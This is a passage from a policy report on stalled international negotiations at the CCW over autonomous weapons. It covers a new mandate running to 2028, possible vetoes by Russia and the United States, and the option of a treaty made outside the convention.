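The new mandate runs until 2028. The conference left the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The word "elaborate" does not prevent states from writing a strong text, and the result could still become a protocol. But Russia or the United States could block a recommendation to make it binding. Foulkes (2026) reports in *Killer robots* that humanitarian organisations warn military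 AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look outside the CCW. States went outside it in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Without the consensus rule, supporters could restore the limit on engagements, define timely deactivation and require a working abort link over populated areas. But a treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out.
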